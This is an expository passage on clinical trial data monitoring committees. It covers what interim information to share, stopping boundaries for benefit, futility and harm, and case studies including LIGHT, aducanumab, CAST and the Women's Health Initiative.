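A committee could give the sponsor more than "continue as designed" but less than the full closed report, such as a single number that looks harmless and that the sponsor would find useful. In 2015, Borg Debono, Mbuagbaw and colleagues asked members of two societies for trialists and biostatisticians about four such numbers (*Survey of professional views on sharing interim results*, 2018).

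| Figure | What it measures | Majority view |
|---|---|---|
| Combined event rate | Share of all patients, in both groups together, who have had an event | Share it (64%) |
| Control event rate | Share of the control group who have had an event | Do not share it (63%) |
| Adaptive conditional power | Chance of a significant final result if the effect seen so far continues | Do not share it (64%) |
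| Unconditional conditional power | Chance of a significant final result if the effect is as large as the sponsor assumed when planning the trial | Do not share it (61%) |

Only 371 of about 3,136 people (12%) responded, and between 208 and 262 answered each of these questions. Most of those who gave a profession were statisticians. The percentages therefore reflect the views of interested specialists, but the arithmetic supports most of their answers.

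In the heart pill trial, the sponsor already knows that 4.6% of all patients have had an event. If the DMC reveals that the rate on placebo is 4.9%, the sponsor can work out that the rate on the pill is 4.3%, because the groups are equal in size.

Adaptive conditional power reveals just as much, though it looks more opaque. Let *t* be the fraction of the planned events that have happened, and let *Z* be how far the pill is ahead, in standard errors. Adaptive conditional power is then Φ((*Z*/√*t* − 1.96)/√(1 − *t*)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With *t* at 0.5 and *Z* at 1.4, as in the heart pill trial, it is about 51%. A sponsor that receives this figure knows *t* and the total number of events, so it can solve for *Z* and then calculate the hazard ratio of 0.88.

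Unconditional conditional power does not show which group is ahead. Respondents opposed sharing it mainly because they thought people would misread it, perhaps by confusing it with the adaptive version.

Borg Debono and colleagues disagree with most of their respondents about sharing the combined event rate. They advise against it because the rate invites guesses about whether the treatment works. If the protocol predicted a placebo rate of 4.9%, a combined rate of 4.6% might suggest that the pill is working, but it could also mean that the pill does nothing and the patients are healthier than expected. The warning against over-reading the number is fair, but it is a weak reason for the DMC to withhold it. As Borg Debono and colleagues acknowledge, the sponsor and steering committee usually know the combined rate already. They also need it to notice that a trial is too small, and the FDA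 lets steering committees follow it.

Half of the 207 survey respondents who answered a question about charters had worked on a trial whose charter specified which interim information to share and with whom. Fifty-five had seen charters that allowed the combined rate to be shared, 19 had seen this for adaptive conditional power, and 16 for the control rate. Some charters allowed sharing only in particular situations, such as a planned futility analysis or a safety problem. Under these charters, a sponsor could legitimately receive a figure that most respondents wanted to keep secret.

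### The LIGHT trial

LIGHT, the naltrexone-bupropion trial, ended early after its sponsor published an interim result. In earlier trials, the drug, sold as Contrave, helped people lose weight but slightly raised their blood pressure and heart rate. The FDA delayed approval and required the developer, Orexigen, to test whether the drug caused heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths. According to Nissen and colleagues, the trial randomised 8,910 overweight or obese patients to the drug or a placebo at 266 American centres.

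LIGHT was a noninferiority trial, meaning it had to rule out a given amount of harm but did not have to show a benefit. Orexigen could seek approval if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio was below 2.0 after about 87 events, roughly a quarter of the planned 378. At the end of the trial, the upper limit had to be below 1.4.

The first hurdle required an exception to the usual secrecy, because a company can't apply for approval with data it hasn't seen. Under the trial's design, a small core team at the sponsor would see the 25% result, while everyone running the trial would stay blind. The FDA agreed to keep the result confidential until the trial ended. Steven Nissen, the Cleveland Clinic cardiologist who led the trial, had helped propose this kind of early approval, according to NEJM's *Diet Drug Study Crashes and Burns in the Wake of Leaked Results* (2015).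 Thomas Fleming, who chaired LIGHT's DMC, proposed it with him.

The 25% result strongly favored the drug, with 35 events on the drug and 59 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 0.59 with an interval from 0.39 to 0.90. It easily ruled out a doubling of risk, and the FDA approved Contrave on 10 September 2014. But Orexigen had shared the result beyond its core team, with more than 100 people inside and outside the company, according to NEJM. By the time of the approval, the FDA had concluded that this violated the company's data access agreement and had undermined confidence in the trial, and it required a second trial to test the 1.4 limit.

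In March 2015 Orexigen made the result public through a patent and a securities filing, without approval from the trial's DMC. In the patent filing, the company claimed that the drug benefited the heart. Its shares rose 32%, according to BioCentury's *Release of Contrave data validates FDA's demand for second trial* (2015). BioWorld reports that an FDA official publicly called the interim results "misleading" and "unreliable".

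By then the DMC had a further planned analysis, at 50% of the expected events. It showed 102 events on placebo and 90 on the drug, for a hazard ratio of 0.88. Cleveland Clinic's announcement, which appears in Fierce Pharma's *Unauthorized Release of Data Compromised Integrity of Study* (2015), gives a 95% interval from 0.66 to 1.17. The apparent benefit had mostly gone, because the second quarter of the trial had gone the other way:

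| Part of the trial | Events on placebo | Events on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 59 | 35 |
| Second quarter | 43 | 55 |
| Both together | 102 | 90 |

The second quarter's ratio of 55 to 43 is 1.28, with a rough 95% interval from 0.86 to 1.91, so it does not show that the drug is harmful. Nissen told NEJM that nobody could be certain whether the early result had been luck or a harm was emerging with longer use.

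The trial's executive steering committee unanimously decided that the March release had made it impossible to finish LIGHT as intended, and negotiated with the companies for six weeks. On 12 May 2015 Orexigen and its partner Takeda announced the end of the trial without giving the 50% interim result. The committee published it separately, arguing that patients were taking the drug in the mistaken belief that it protected their hearts. Orexigen's shares fell 14%, according to BioCentury's *Orexigen falls after LIGHT update and trial termination* (2015). The second release ended any remaining secrecy, but the first had already misled people, and the committee had by then given up on completing the trial.

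The final report did not answer the question about the 1.4 limit, because the protocol reserved that test for the full 378 events and did not allow the trial to stop early for passing it. Nissen and colleagues give an adjusted interval for the 50% result with an upper limit of 1.34, but claiming safety at that point would have repeated Orexigen's mistake of treating an interim result as final.

The leak was the reason LIGHT stopped, but the trial might not have given a clear answer even without it. About three-quarters of the patients assigned to the drug stopped taking it at some point, some because the protocol required them to stop if they had not lost enough weight. When most of a group is off the drug, its event rate moves closer to the placebo group's, which can make a harmful drug look safe.

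Cleveland Clinic's *Controversial Study Evaluating Cardiovascular Safety Of Anti-Obesity Drug Is Inconclusive* reported in March 2016 that a replacement trial, CONVENE, was under way but would not have results for another three to four years. Contrave was already on the market. Caffrey's *Results and Lessons From the Abandoned LIGHT Study* describes an editorial, published with LIGHT's results, which warned that a repeat of the LIGHT episode could force the FDA to demand complete safety data before approving a drug. Other companies would then lose the option of early approval because one sponsor had misused it.

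## Statistical limits for stopping early for benefit or futility

LIGHT's early result would have been statistically significant in a finished trial, but its halfway result would not have been. Interim results change like this in ordinary trials too, so a DMC and the sponsor agree in advance how strong an early result has to be before the committee considers stopping.

### Why repeated looks produce false findings

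Most stopping rules use the z statistic, which is the gap between two groups divided by the standard error, the typical size of the gap that luck alone produces. With *a* events on the drug, *b* on placebo and groups of equal size, z is roughly (*b* − *a*)/√(*a* + *b*). LIGHT's early result gives (59 − 35)/√(59 + 35), or 2.5, and its halfway result gives (102 − 90)/√(102 + 90), or 0.9. If a drug does nothing, z has a 5% chance of being above 1.96 or below −1.96 in a single analysis, and researchers conventionally accept that risk of a false finding.

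Each extra look at the data raises the chance of a false finding. A committee that looks five times at equal intervals, and stops the first time z passes 1.96 in either direction, has about a 14% chance of a false finding. With ten looks the chance is about 19%, and with twenty about 25%. Five separate trials would have a 23% chance of at least one false finding. The chance is lower for five looks at one trial because the looks share much of their data. If a committee looks after fractions *s* and *t* of the data, with *s* the smaller, the correlation between the two z values is √(*s*/*t*).

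According to Ellenberg, investigators in early clinical trials often watched the data and stopped as soon as the results reached nominal significance. In the 1970s and 1980s, statisticians worked out ways to stop early without the added risk of false positives that this practice created.

### Three boundaries

A stopping boundary replaces 1.96 with a stricter limit, so that the chance of a false finding over all the looks together stays at 5%. For *K* equally spaced looks, the best-known boundaries set these limits at look *k*:

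- **Pocock (1977):** z must reach the same constant at every look. For five looks the constant is 2.41.
- **O'Brien and Fleming (1979):** z must reach *C*√(*K*/*k*), which starts very high and falls. For five looks *C* is 2.04. The Fleming here is Thomas Fleming, who later chaired LIGHT's DMC.
- **Haybittle and Peto (1970s):** z must reach 3 at every interim look and 1.96 at the end. This takes the total slightly above 5%, but four looks at a limit of 3 can add at most 1.1 percentage points.

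A hypothetical trial of a heart failure drug shows how much these rules differ. The sponsor plans to continue the trial until 500 patients have died, and the DMC reviews the data after every 100 deaths.

| Deaths on drug / placebo | Hazard ratio | z | Pocock limit | O'Brien–Fleming limit | Haybittle–Peto limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 60 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3 |
| 82 / 118 | 0.69 | 2.55 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3 |
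| 126 / 174 | 0.72 | 2.77 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3 |
| 175 / 225 | 0.78 | 2.50 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3 |
| 222 / 278 | 0.80 | 2.50 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

A committee that used a limit of 1.96 at every look would stop the trial at the first one. It would stop at the second look under Pocock's rule and at the third under O'Brien and Fleming's, and it would let the trial run to the end under Haybittle and Peto's. In all four cases it would conclude that the drug saves lives, but the reported cut in the death rate would be 33%, 31%, 28% and 20% respectively.

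The O'Brien–Fleming rule is easier to understand in deaths than as a list of z values. In this trial, it amounts to stopping at any look where the drug group has at least 46 fewer deaths than the control group. At the first look, that would require 27 deaths against 73, so only an extraordinarily effective drug could meet the limit then.

Pocock's rule makes early stopping much easier but requires stronger evidence at the final analysis. If the trial finished with 225 deaths against 275, z would be 2.24, and the drug would succeed under O'Brien and Fleming's rule but fail under Pocock's. A sponsor that expects to need the whole trial therefore has good reason to prefer O'Brien and Fleming's rule, which leaves the final test almost unchanged.

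### Spending the 5% over time

These formulas assume a fixed number of evenly spaced looks, but committees meet when their members are free, and deaths don't occur at regular intervals. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this in 1983 with a spending function, α(*t*), which states how much of the 5% false-positive risk the committee may have used once a fraction *t* of the planned events has happened. It rises from 0 at the start of the trial to 0.05 at the end.

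At each look, the statistician sets the limit so that the chance of crossing it for the first time at that look, if the drug does nothing, equals α(*t*) now minus α(*t*) at the previous look. Two common choices imitate the older boundaries:

- O'Brien–Fleming type: α(*t*) = 4(1 − Φ(2.24/√*t*))
- Pocock type: α(*t*) = 0.05 × ln(1 + (*e* − 1)*t*)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function. When 60% of the planned deaths have occurred, the first function has released less than 0.8 of the possible 5 percentage points, and the second has released 3.5.

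If the heart failure committee first meets after 130 deaths instead of 100, the O'Brien–Fleming type of function lowers the limit from 4.88 to 4.24. Nobody has to fix the number of meetings in advance, but their timing must not depend on the results. If a committee calls an extra meeting because z is just short of the limit, it adds a chance of crossing the limit by luck that the calculation does not account for.

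Regulators accept this flexibility. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a draft ICH guideline on trials with preplanned changes that depend on interim results, the simplest of which is stopping early. The draft allows analyses to fall somewhat off schedule to fit the committee's calendar, as long as the method still controls the risk of a false finding. It also limits how early the first analysis for benefit should come, since a trial that stops quickly has followed fewer patients for less time and may have missed a harm. For a drug taken for years to treat a condition that isn't life-threatening, this may rule out stopping early for benefit altogether.

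### Futility depends on an assumption

A DMC can also recommend stopping a trial that is very unlikely to succeed. This spares patients a drug that probably does nothing and saves the sponsor money. The main risk is then abandoning a drug that works.

The usual tool is conditional power. The earlier formula for its adaptive version covers only the case in which the current trend continues, but a more general one allows any assumption about the rest of the trial. Let *θ* be the value that z would average at the end of the trial if the assumed effect were real throughout. Then:

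conditional power = Φ((*z*√*t* + *θ*(1 − *t*) − 1.96)/√(1 − *t*))

The first term is what the trial has already banked, and the second is what the assumed effect should add.

In a version of the heart failure trial with a worse start, there have been 250 deaths by the halfway point, 121 on the drug and 129 on placebo, so z is about 0.5. The sponsor chose 500 deaths to give the trial a 90% chance of success if the drug cuts the death rate by 25%. Under that design assumption, *θ* is 3.24. If the current trend continues instead, *θ* is 0.5/√0.5, or about 0.71.

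| Assumption about the rest of the trial | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The drug does nothing | 1% |
| The current trend continues (a 6% cut in the death rate) | 4% |
| The drug works as well as the sponsor planned (a 25% cut) | 51% |

The data are the same in every row, but a committee told to stop the trial when the chance falls below 20% would stop under the second assumption and continue under the third.

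Neither assumption is obviously right. If the drug really cut deaths by 25%, a halfway result this poor would occur only about 4% of the time, so the planned effect now looks doubtful. But the current trend is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.73 to 1.20 and just includes the planned 0.75. One compromise is to average the conditional power over the effects the data make plausible, which gives about 10.5% here.

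The choice of rule also determines the balance between the risk of continuing a trial of a useless drug and the risk of stopping a trial of one that works. A committee that looks at the data once, halfway through, and stops if the trial has less than a 20% chance of success on the current trend would stop about 83% of trials of a useless drug. It would also stop about 9% of trials of a drug that works exactly as planned, though some of those would have failed anyway.

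### The aducanumab trials

The best-known dispute over a futility stop concerns aducanumab, an antibody from Biogen that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two trials with the same design, EMERGE with 1,638 patients and ENGAGE with 1,647. Each compared a low dose and a high dose with placebo over 78 weeks. The endpoint was a dementia rating from 0 to 18, with higher scores meaning worse impairment.

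The plan included a futility analysis once about half the patients had been enrolled long enough to finish. The trials would count as futile if conditional power was below 20% for both doses in both trials. To calculate it, the statisticians assumed that patients still in either trial would do as well as patients across the two trials had done on average so far. Pooling seemed reasonable because the trials used the same drug and protocol, so the combined data should predict either trial's future results better than that trial's data alone.

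Pooling can lead to stopping a promising trial, though, when the other trial is doing badly. Suppose two trials with the same design are halfway through, one with a z of 1.6 and the other with −1.2. If the better trial continues on its own trend, it has a 67% chance of success. If it follows the average of the two trends from then on, its chance falls to 17%, and a rule that stops trials with less than a 20% chance would stop both.

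On 21 March 2019 Biogen announced that it was stopping both trials based on the independent DMC's futility analysis. That analysis used data up to 26 December 2018 from 1,748 patients who had had time to finish, and more data had come in during the 12 weeks before the announcement. On 22 October 2019 the company said that the larger dataset showed a benefit in EMERGE and that it would apply for approval.

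*Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Budd Haeberlein and colleagues, 2022) reported the final results. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points less than those on placebo (95% interval 0.09 to 0.69 less), a 22% smaller decline. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose declined 0.03 points more than those on placebo (95% interval 0.26 less to 0.33 more).

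Biogen argued that the pooling assumption had failed because the trials had diverged. A protocol change during the trials had raised the dose for some patients, and Biogen said it came early enough to benefit more of those in EMERGE. This may be true, but Biogen came up with the explanation after seeing the results, and in ENGAGE the low dose did better than the high one. Chance is a serious rival explanation. The two high-dose results differ by 0.42 points, with a standard error of about 0.21, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about one comparison out of twenty. Averaging the two trials gives a benefit of about 0.18 points, with a rough interval from 0.39 points better to 0.03 worse.

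So the futility analysis was wrong about EMERGE taken alone, but it is much less clear that it was wrong about the drug. Stopping early made that question harder to settle because it cut short data collection that might have answered it. In November 2020, none of the 11 members of the FDA's advisory panel voted to treat EMERGE as primary evidence that the drug worked. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021 because it cleared amyloid, and Biogen announced in January 2024 that it was giving up the drug.

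A committee monitoring twin trials could reduce this danger by asking for conditional power under both assumptions, pooled and separate, and treating a wide gap between the results as a reason to wait. It would normally be free to wait under the FDA's E20 draft, which recommends nonbinding futility rules. A committee can override such rules without raising the risk of a false finding.

Stopping weak trials early removes some that would have succeeded by chance, so a futility rule by itself pushes the false-finding rate below 5%. If the rule is binding, the sponsor makes the test for benefit slightly easier to pass, which brings the rate back up to 5%. The rate can then go above 5% if the committee ignores the rule and continues the trial. With a nonbinding rule, the sponsor leaves the test for benefit unchanged, so the committee can continue because of other evidence, such as good results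 on a second endpoint, without pushing the rate above 5%.

### Whether early stopping exaggerates benefits

Trials stopped early for benefit tend to overestimate that benefit, even when they use stopping boundaries. The table for the heart failure trial shows that the earlier the committee had stopped, the larger the reported benefit would have been. A trial tends to cross a boundary when the drug works and chance also favors it, and the published result then includes the effect of chance.

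In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (2010), Bassler, Briel, Montori and colleagues compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 completed trials on the same 63 medical questions. For each question, they divided the relative risk in the stopped trials by the relative risk in the completed ones. The pooled ratio was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the relative risk in completed trials of a drug were 0.80, the relative risk in trials that stopped early would typically be about 0.57.

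For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together showed no significant benefit. The gap between stopped and completed trials was largest when the stopped trials had fewer than 500 events. A formal stopping rule made no difference to the gap. This makes sense because stopping boundaries limit how often a useless drug appears to work, but they don't limit how much a useful drug's benefit is overestimated.

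The paper drew several replies, including letters from Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor and from Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes. According to Ellenberg's summary, the critics argue that trials which stop early obviously show larger effects and that there is nothing sinister in this. They argue that any upward bias is small and that statisticians know how to correct it. They also question whether it is ethical to continue a trial of a proven, life-saving treatment only to measure its effect slightly more precisely.

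Much of the disagreement is about which trials to average. For example, a large number of identical trials might test a drug that truly cuts the death rate by 20%. Each plans for 500 deaths and has one interim look after 250, with an O'Brien–Fleming limit of 2.80. About 15% of the trials stop at that look, and their hazard ratios average 0.66. The other 85% run to the end and average 0.81. When each trial is weighted by its number of deaths, the average across all of them is 0.80, the true value.

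The critics are therefore right that early stopping does not mislead someone who pools every trial. Excluding the stopped trials would be a mistake, because the remaining ones slightly underestimate the benefit. But a doctor who reads only a stopped trial sees a 34% reduction when the true reduction is 20%. Often that is the only trial, partly because an early success makes another hard to justify. Bassler and colleagues' warning matters most in that situation, although their ratio of 0.71 probably overstates the effect of luck, since some of the stopped trials may have tested a better dose or enrolled patients who benefited more.

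The size of a benefit matters most when a drug also does harm, because it determines whether the drug is worth taking. When the endpoint is death and the drug is fairly safe, the ethical objection to continuing a trial for a better estimate is stronger. At the third look in the heart failure trial, the committee would have expected about 84 of the next 200 deaths to occur on the drug and 116 on placebo if the trend held. Continuing would have meant accepting about 32 extra deaths among patients on placebo. The actual split was 96 to 104, an excess of eight, but no committee could have known that in advance.

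Statistical adjustment helps correct the exaggeration. Under the FDA's E20 draft, sponsors should plan, before the trial, an estimate and a confidence interval that allow for the chance of an early stop. If they stop for benefit, they should report both the interim analysis that triggered the stop and an analysis that includes the data that arrived while staff were still checking and adjudicating events. The regulator can then see whether the benefit shrank between the two.

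### When a committee may ignore a boundary

Statisticians and regulators treat stopping boundaries as guidelines, because z measures the effect on one endpoint and a committee has to judge the whole trial. Ellenberg gives the example of a drug that crosses the boundary for benefit just as an unexpected safety problem appears. If the committee needs more data to learn whether the benefit outweighs the harm, it would be right to continue the trial.

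She is less sympathetic to a committee that continues because its members doubt the effect is as large as it looks. Such doubts are often justified, as the heart failure trial shows. But the members could have predicted them before seeing any data, and she thinks they should have asked for a stricter boundary at the start. If they wait, the patients are relying on a stopping rule that the committee never meant to follow.

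Continuing a trial after its results cross the boundary cannot raise the chance of a false finding, provided the drug still has to pass a later test. The chance does rise if a committee stops the trial before the results reach the boundary and lets the sponsor claim success, because the committee is in effect stopping when the results look good. A committee needs less evidence to stop a trial early for harm.

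Under the FDA's E20 draft, sponsors should discuss the stopping rules with the committee beforehand and confirm that it understands and supports them. The plan should acknowledge that the committee may depart from a rule and outline possible reasons for doing so. The protocol should make clear when a statistical method is valid only if everyone follows the rule exactly. Much of this is already in the FDA's 2024 draft on DMCs. Under that draft, the stopping criteria belong in the charter, and both the committee and the trial's leaders must agree to them.

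E20 is still a draft. ICH endorsed it on 25 June 2025, and the FDA issued it for comment that September. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported in February 2026 that companies broadly praised the draft but objected to having to justify an adaptive design more fully than a conventional one. ICH did not adopt E20 at its June 2026 meeting; the only final guideline that Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* lists from that meeting is an annex on good clinical practice. ICH scheduled its next assembly for 17 and 18 November 2026. Existing regional guidance remains valid until ICH adopts a final text.

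## Why less evidence is needed to stop for harm

A DMC usually needs less evidence to stop a trial because the drug looks harmful than because it seems to work. The FDA calls this "usually appropriate" in its 2024 draft guidance.

Suppose a trial's plan calls for five analyses of the data, the last after about 180 deaths. At the second analysis, 45 patients have died on the drug and 28 on the control treatment, in groups of equal size. The difference gives a z-score of 17/√73, or about 2.0, in the direction of harm. A committee with a harm limit of 1.96 would consider stopping. If the figures were reversed, the evidence of benefit would be equally strong, but the O'Brien–Fleming limit for benefit at that analysis is 3.23. The committee would continue the trial unless at least 51 of the 73 deaths had been in the control group.

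### The argument for a lower limit

One premise is that the committee has a duty to the people in the trial. They agreed to take a treatment that might turn out better or worse than the alternative, but not to stay on the worse one so that researchers could be surer that it was worse.

Another reason is that continuing a trial of a harmful drug kills people, which is worse than mistakenly stopping a trial of a harmless new drug and depriving patients of something they did not have before. In the heart failure trial described earlier, with a look after every 100 deaths, a drug that raised the death rate by half would split the first 100 deaths roughly 60 to 40. That result would cross a harm limit of 1.96 at the first look about half the time. It would cross a harm limit that mirrored the O'Brien–Fleming limit for benefit, 4.56 at that look, less than 1% of the time. If the trial then continued,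 the next 100 deaths would include another 20 or so extra deaths on the drug.

The last premise is that doctors need to be convinced to start using a new drug, but not to continue without it. *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials* (DeMets, Pocock and Julian, 1999) gives the example of CONSENSUS-II, which tested enalapril in 6,090 patients who had just had a heart attack. After six months, 11.0% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 10.2% on placebo, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.26). The committee still recommended stopping, because the data had ruled out a benefit. Since doctors did not routinely give the drug in this way, patients had nothing to gain from learning whether it was useless or harmful.

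This premise fails when a drug is already widely used, because doctors who have prescribed it for years will want strong evidence before they give it up. DeMets and colleagues would therefore require a stronger harmful trend before stopping a trial of such a drug than a trial of a new one. This is hard to reconcile with the duty to participants, who are in just as much danger either way. In effect, patients in the trial accept more risk for the benefit of the much larger number taking the drug outside it.

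Like a nonbinding futility rule, a lower harm limit does not raise the chance that a useless drug will pass.

### What false alarms cost

Requiring less evidence to stop for harm means the committee will sometimes stop a trial of a harmless drug. If a drug does nothing, a single look at the data has a 2.5% chance of giving a z beyond 1.96 in the direction of harm, and five looks have about a 7% chance of doing so at least once. Raising the limit to 2.12 at every look lowers the chance over five looks to 5%, and raising it to 2.41 lowers it to 2.5%.

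These figures are for a drug with no effect. The risk to a useful drug is much smaller because its benefit moves z away from the harm limit. In the heart failure trial, a drug that cut the death rate by 25% would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of crossing the 1.96 harm limit at any look. But useful drugs do sometimes look harmful early in a trial. Early in ISIS-1, a trial of the beta-blocker atenolol after a heart attack, deaths on the drug were about two standard errors too high. The committee let the trial continue, and the final results, from some 16,000 patients, showed that atenolol cut mortality by 15%. DeMets and colleagues call reversals on this scale uncommon, but note that a drug rarely gets a second chance. If the committee had stopped ISIS-1, atenolol's reputation might never have recovered.

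Side effects are a bigger source of false alarms, because a drug that prevents many deaths may have no effect on the liver, and then its benefit doesn't move the liver figures away from the limit. A committee that checks five unrelated side effects five times each, with a limit of 1.96, has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm.

Rare harms make this worse. If five patients on the drug have liver failure and none on control do, z is 2.24, which implies about a 1.3% chance of a result this bad if the drug is harmless. But the z formula is unreliable for such small counts, and the true chance that all five events fall in the drug group is 1 in 32, or 3.1%.

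Sometimes an early harm is real but does not last, or does not settle whether the drug is worth taking. In HERS, a trial of hormone therapy in women with heart disease, the risk of heart disease events in the hormone group was 1.8 times that in the placebo group after a year. After four years the two groups were about equal. In the interview study *You have to keep your nerve on a DMC*, DMC members who work on neonatal intensive care trials warned of effects that had appeared and then disappeared as the data accumulated.

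The FDA's main exception is for trials in which a benefit also seems to be emerging, because it may then be worth measuring the harm more precisely. The PROMISE trial of milrinone, a heart failure drug, is an uncomfortable example. Milrinone improved heart function and the ability to exercise, and some patients might have accepted a higher risk of dying for a better daily life. The committee therefore waited as deaths mounted, and recommended stopping when there had been 168 on the drug and 127 on placebo. DeMets and colleagues write that the committee would not have waited so long without those advantages.

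### Ways of writing the rule

The simplest asymmetric rule is a lower z limit for harm. MERIT-HF, a trial of the beta-blocker metoprolol in heart failure, required a z of 3.5 to stop early for benefit. Its limit for harm started at 2.6 and fell to 2.3, because doctors suspected that beta-blockers might be dangerous for these patients. The trial crossed the limit for benefit halfway through. Other trials use a p-value as the limit, including one that tested a ventilation technique in patients with severe lung failure. *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* set that trial's limit at p < 0.01 for higher mortality at 28 days and described this as evidence beyond a reasonable doubt.

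A plan can also set a separate limit for each adverse event that people have reason to fear, or combine benefits and harms in one index, and the Women's Health Initiative did both.

Bayesian rules take earlier evidence into account. In the trial with 45 deaths against 28, a committee with no prior opinion would put the probability that the drug raises the death rate at about 98%. If an earlier trial of the same drug had 43 deaths on the drug and 57 on control, a committee that weighted the deaths in both trials equally would have 88 deaths against 85, and the probability would fall to about 58%.

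Weighing new results against an earlier trial is only as reliable as the earlier trial. In a small trial of vesnarinone, another heart failure drug, 13 patients died on a 60 mg dose and 33 on placebo. When a much larger trial, VEST, began to show more deaths on the drug, its committee used Bayesian methods to weigh the new results against the old and let the trial continue. VEST ended with 292 deaths on that dose and 242 on placebo. The early success had probably been luck, and giving it weight delayed the finding of harm. But stopping sooner would have left doctors with two conflicting trials of a drug that many of them were eager to use.

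Some committees have no formal stopping rule. *Improving outcomes in adult patients who self-harm*, the protocol for a trial of a brief psychological treatment, gives the DMC unblinded safety data but no predefined stopping criteria. Having no criteria is easier to defend when nobody can say in advance what form a harm would take, but it leaves the members with no rule to cite if the sponsor disagrees with them.

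### CAST

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began with no limit for harm. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s gave many of them drugs to suppress the extra beats. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored CAST to find out whether three of these drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, prevented sudden death. The investigators planned a one-sided test, which checks only for benefit. They reasoned, according to DeMets and Friedman's *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, that proving harm was not the aim and that no committee would let a trial run long enough to prove it.

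At its March 1987 meeting, three months before the first patient enrolled, the DMC tightened the significance level for benefit from a one-sided 5% to a one-sided 2.5% and added a matching limit for harm. It called the harm limit advisory because it did not want to have to wait for the results to reach that limit before acting.

In September 1988 the committee saw its first outcome data, with the groups labelled X and Y. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in group X and 19 among 571 in group Y. The members chose not to find out which group was on the drugs. They had only about 5% of the expected events, and the trial was meant to test long-term use. A committee can work like this only if its stopping limits are symmetric, because it can't apply a lower limit for harm without knowing which group is on the drugs.

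The trial's coordinating centre updated its counts each month, and the gap between the groups widened. On a conference call on 2 March 1989, the committee's members learned that group Y was taking the drugs. They asked the centre to verify the treatment codes and check with the hospitals for unreported deaths. By the time they met in April, 33 patients on encainide or flecainide had died suddenly, compared with 9 on placebo. Deaths from any cause were 56 and 22. The committee recommended stopping both drugs when about 15% of the planned events had occurred.

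CAST supports having a limit for harm more than it supports setting that limit low. Its harm limit was as strict as its limit for benefit, and the difference in sudden deaths had a z-score of about 3.7. Both drugs were already on the market, so the evidence had to be strong enough to change what doctors did.

The trial also shows how late reports of deaths can create a false crossing. The count in September 1988, 3 deaths against 19, would have crossed the harm limit. The true count at that time, including deaths the hospitals had not yet reported, was 10 against 22, which would not have crossed it. If a committee had stopped the trial on the first count, the late reports would then have reduced the z from 3.4 to 2.1. The risk is greater with a low limit, because fewer missing reports are enough to cause a false crossing.

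Testing of moricizine continued in a second trial, CAST-II, with a limit that required less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. The investigators also added a placebo group to the two-week run-in, when patients first tried the drug, because deaths in that period had seemed high and there had been nothing to compare them with. By April 1991, 12 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo had died suddenly during the run-in. The difference did not cross the limit, and the committee decided to look again in three months. By July the count was 15 to 3 and the chance that the main trial would show a benefit had fallen from just under 30% to below 10%, so the committee recommended stopping.

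### The Women's Health Initiative

The Women's Health Initiative had to monitor many diseases at once. One of its trials gave 16,608 women oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo, mainly to see whether the hormones prevented coronary heart disease. The main harm feared was breast cancer. To write the monitoring plan, the statisticians drew up imaginary interim results with different mixtures of benefit and harm, asked the DMC's members whether they would stop the trial in each case, and built rules to match the answers (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007, *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials*).

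The plan allowed a 5% risk of a false finding of benefit and a 10% risk of a false finding of harm, since the participants were healthy women. It also used a global index, which counts each woman once, at her first heart attack, stroke, cancer or other listed event. The committee would consider stopping for benefit only if the results for heart disease and the index both crossed their limits. It would consider stopping for harm if the result for any listed disease crossed its limit and the index had a z-score below −1.0, which is a fairly weak requirement.

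These are the results of the committee's tenth analysis, which used data up to the end of February 2002. Negative z values mean that the hormone group did worse.

| Outcome | Hormones (8,506 women) | Placebo (8,102 women) | Weighted z | Unweighted z | Harm limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 160 | 119 | −1.23 | −2.09 | −3.25 |
| Stroke | 120 | 80 | −2.33 | −2.41 | −3.25 |
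| Pulmonary embolism (clot in the lung) | 66 | 31 | −2.17 | −3.23 | −3.25 |
| Breast cancer | 160 | 116 | −3.19 | −2.05 | −2.32 |
| Hip fracture | 42 | 61 | 1.89 | 2.20 | −3.25 |
| Colorectal cancer | 41 | 63 | 2.73 | 2.51 | −3.25 |
| Global index | 713 | 592 | −1.62 | −2.38 | −1.00 |

Only breast cancer crossed its limit. For every other disease, the statisticians had divided the 10% allowance by seven to avoid false alarms from testing so many outcomes, which moved the limit to −3.25. The limit for a benefit on heart disease at the same analysis was 2.68. So although the plan was supposed to require less evidence for harm, it required more evidence to stop for a rise in heart disease than for a fall.

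Even the breast cancer result depended on the choice of statistic. The designers expected hormones to take years to affect disease, so the weighted statistic gives early events little weight and reaches full weight after three years for heart disease and ten for cancer. This increased the influence of later breast cancers and reduced that of early clots. Without the weights, breast cancer would not have crossed its limit and pulmonary embolism would have missed its own by 0.02. The protocol had specified the weights in advance, so nobody chose them to get this result, but they are badly suited to detecting early harms.

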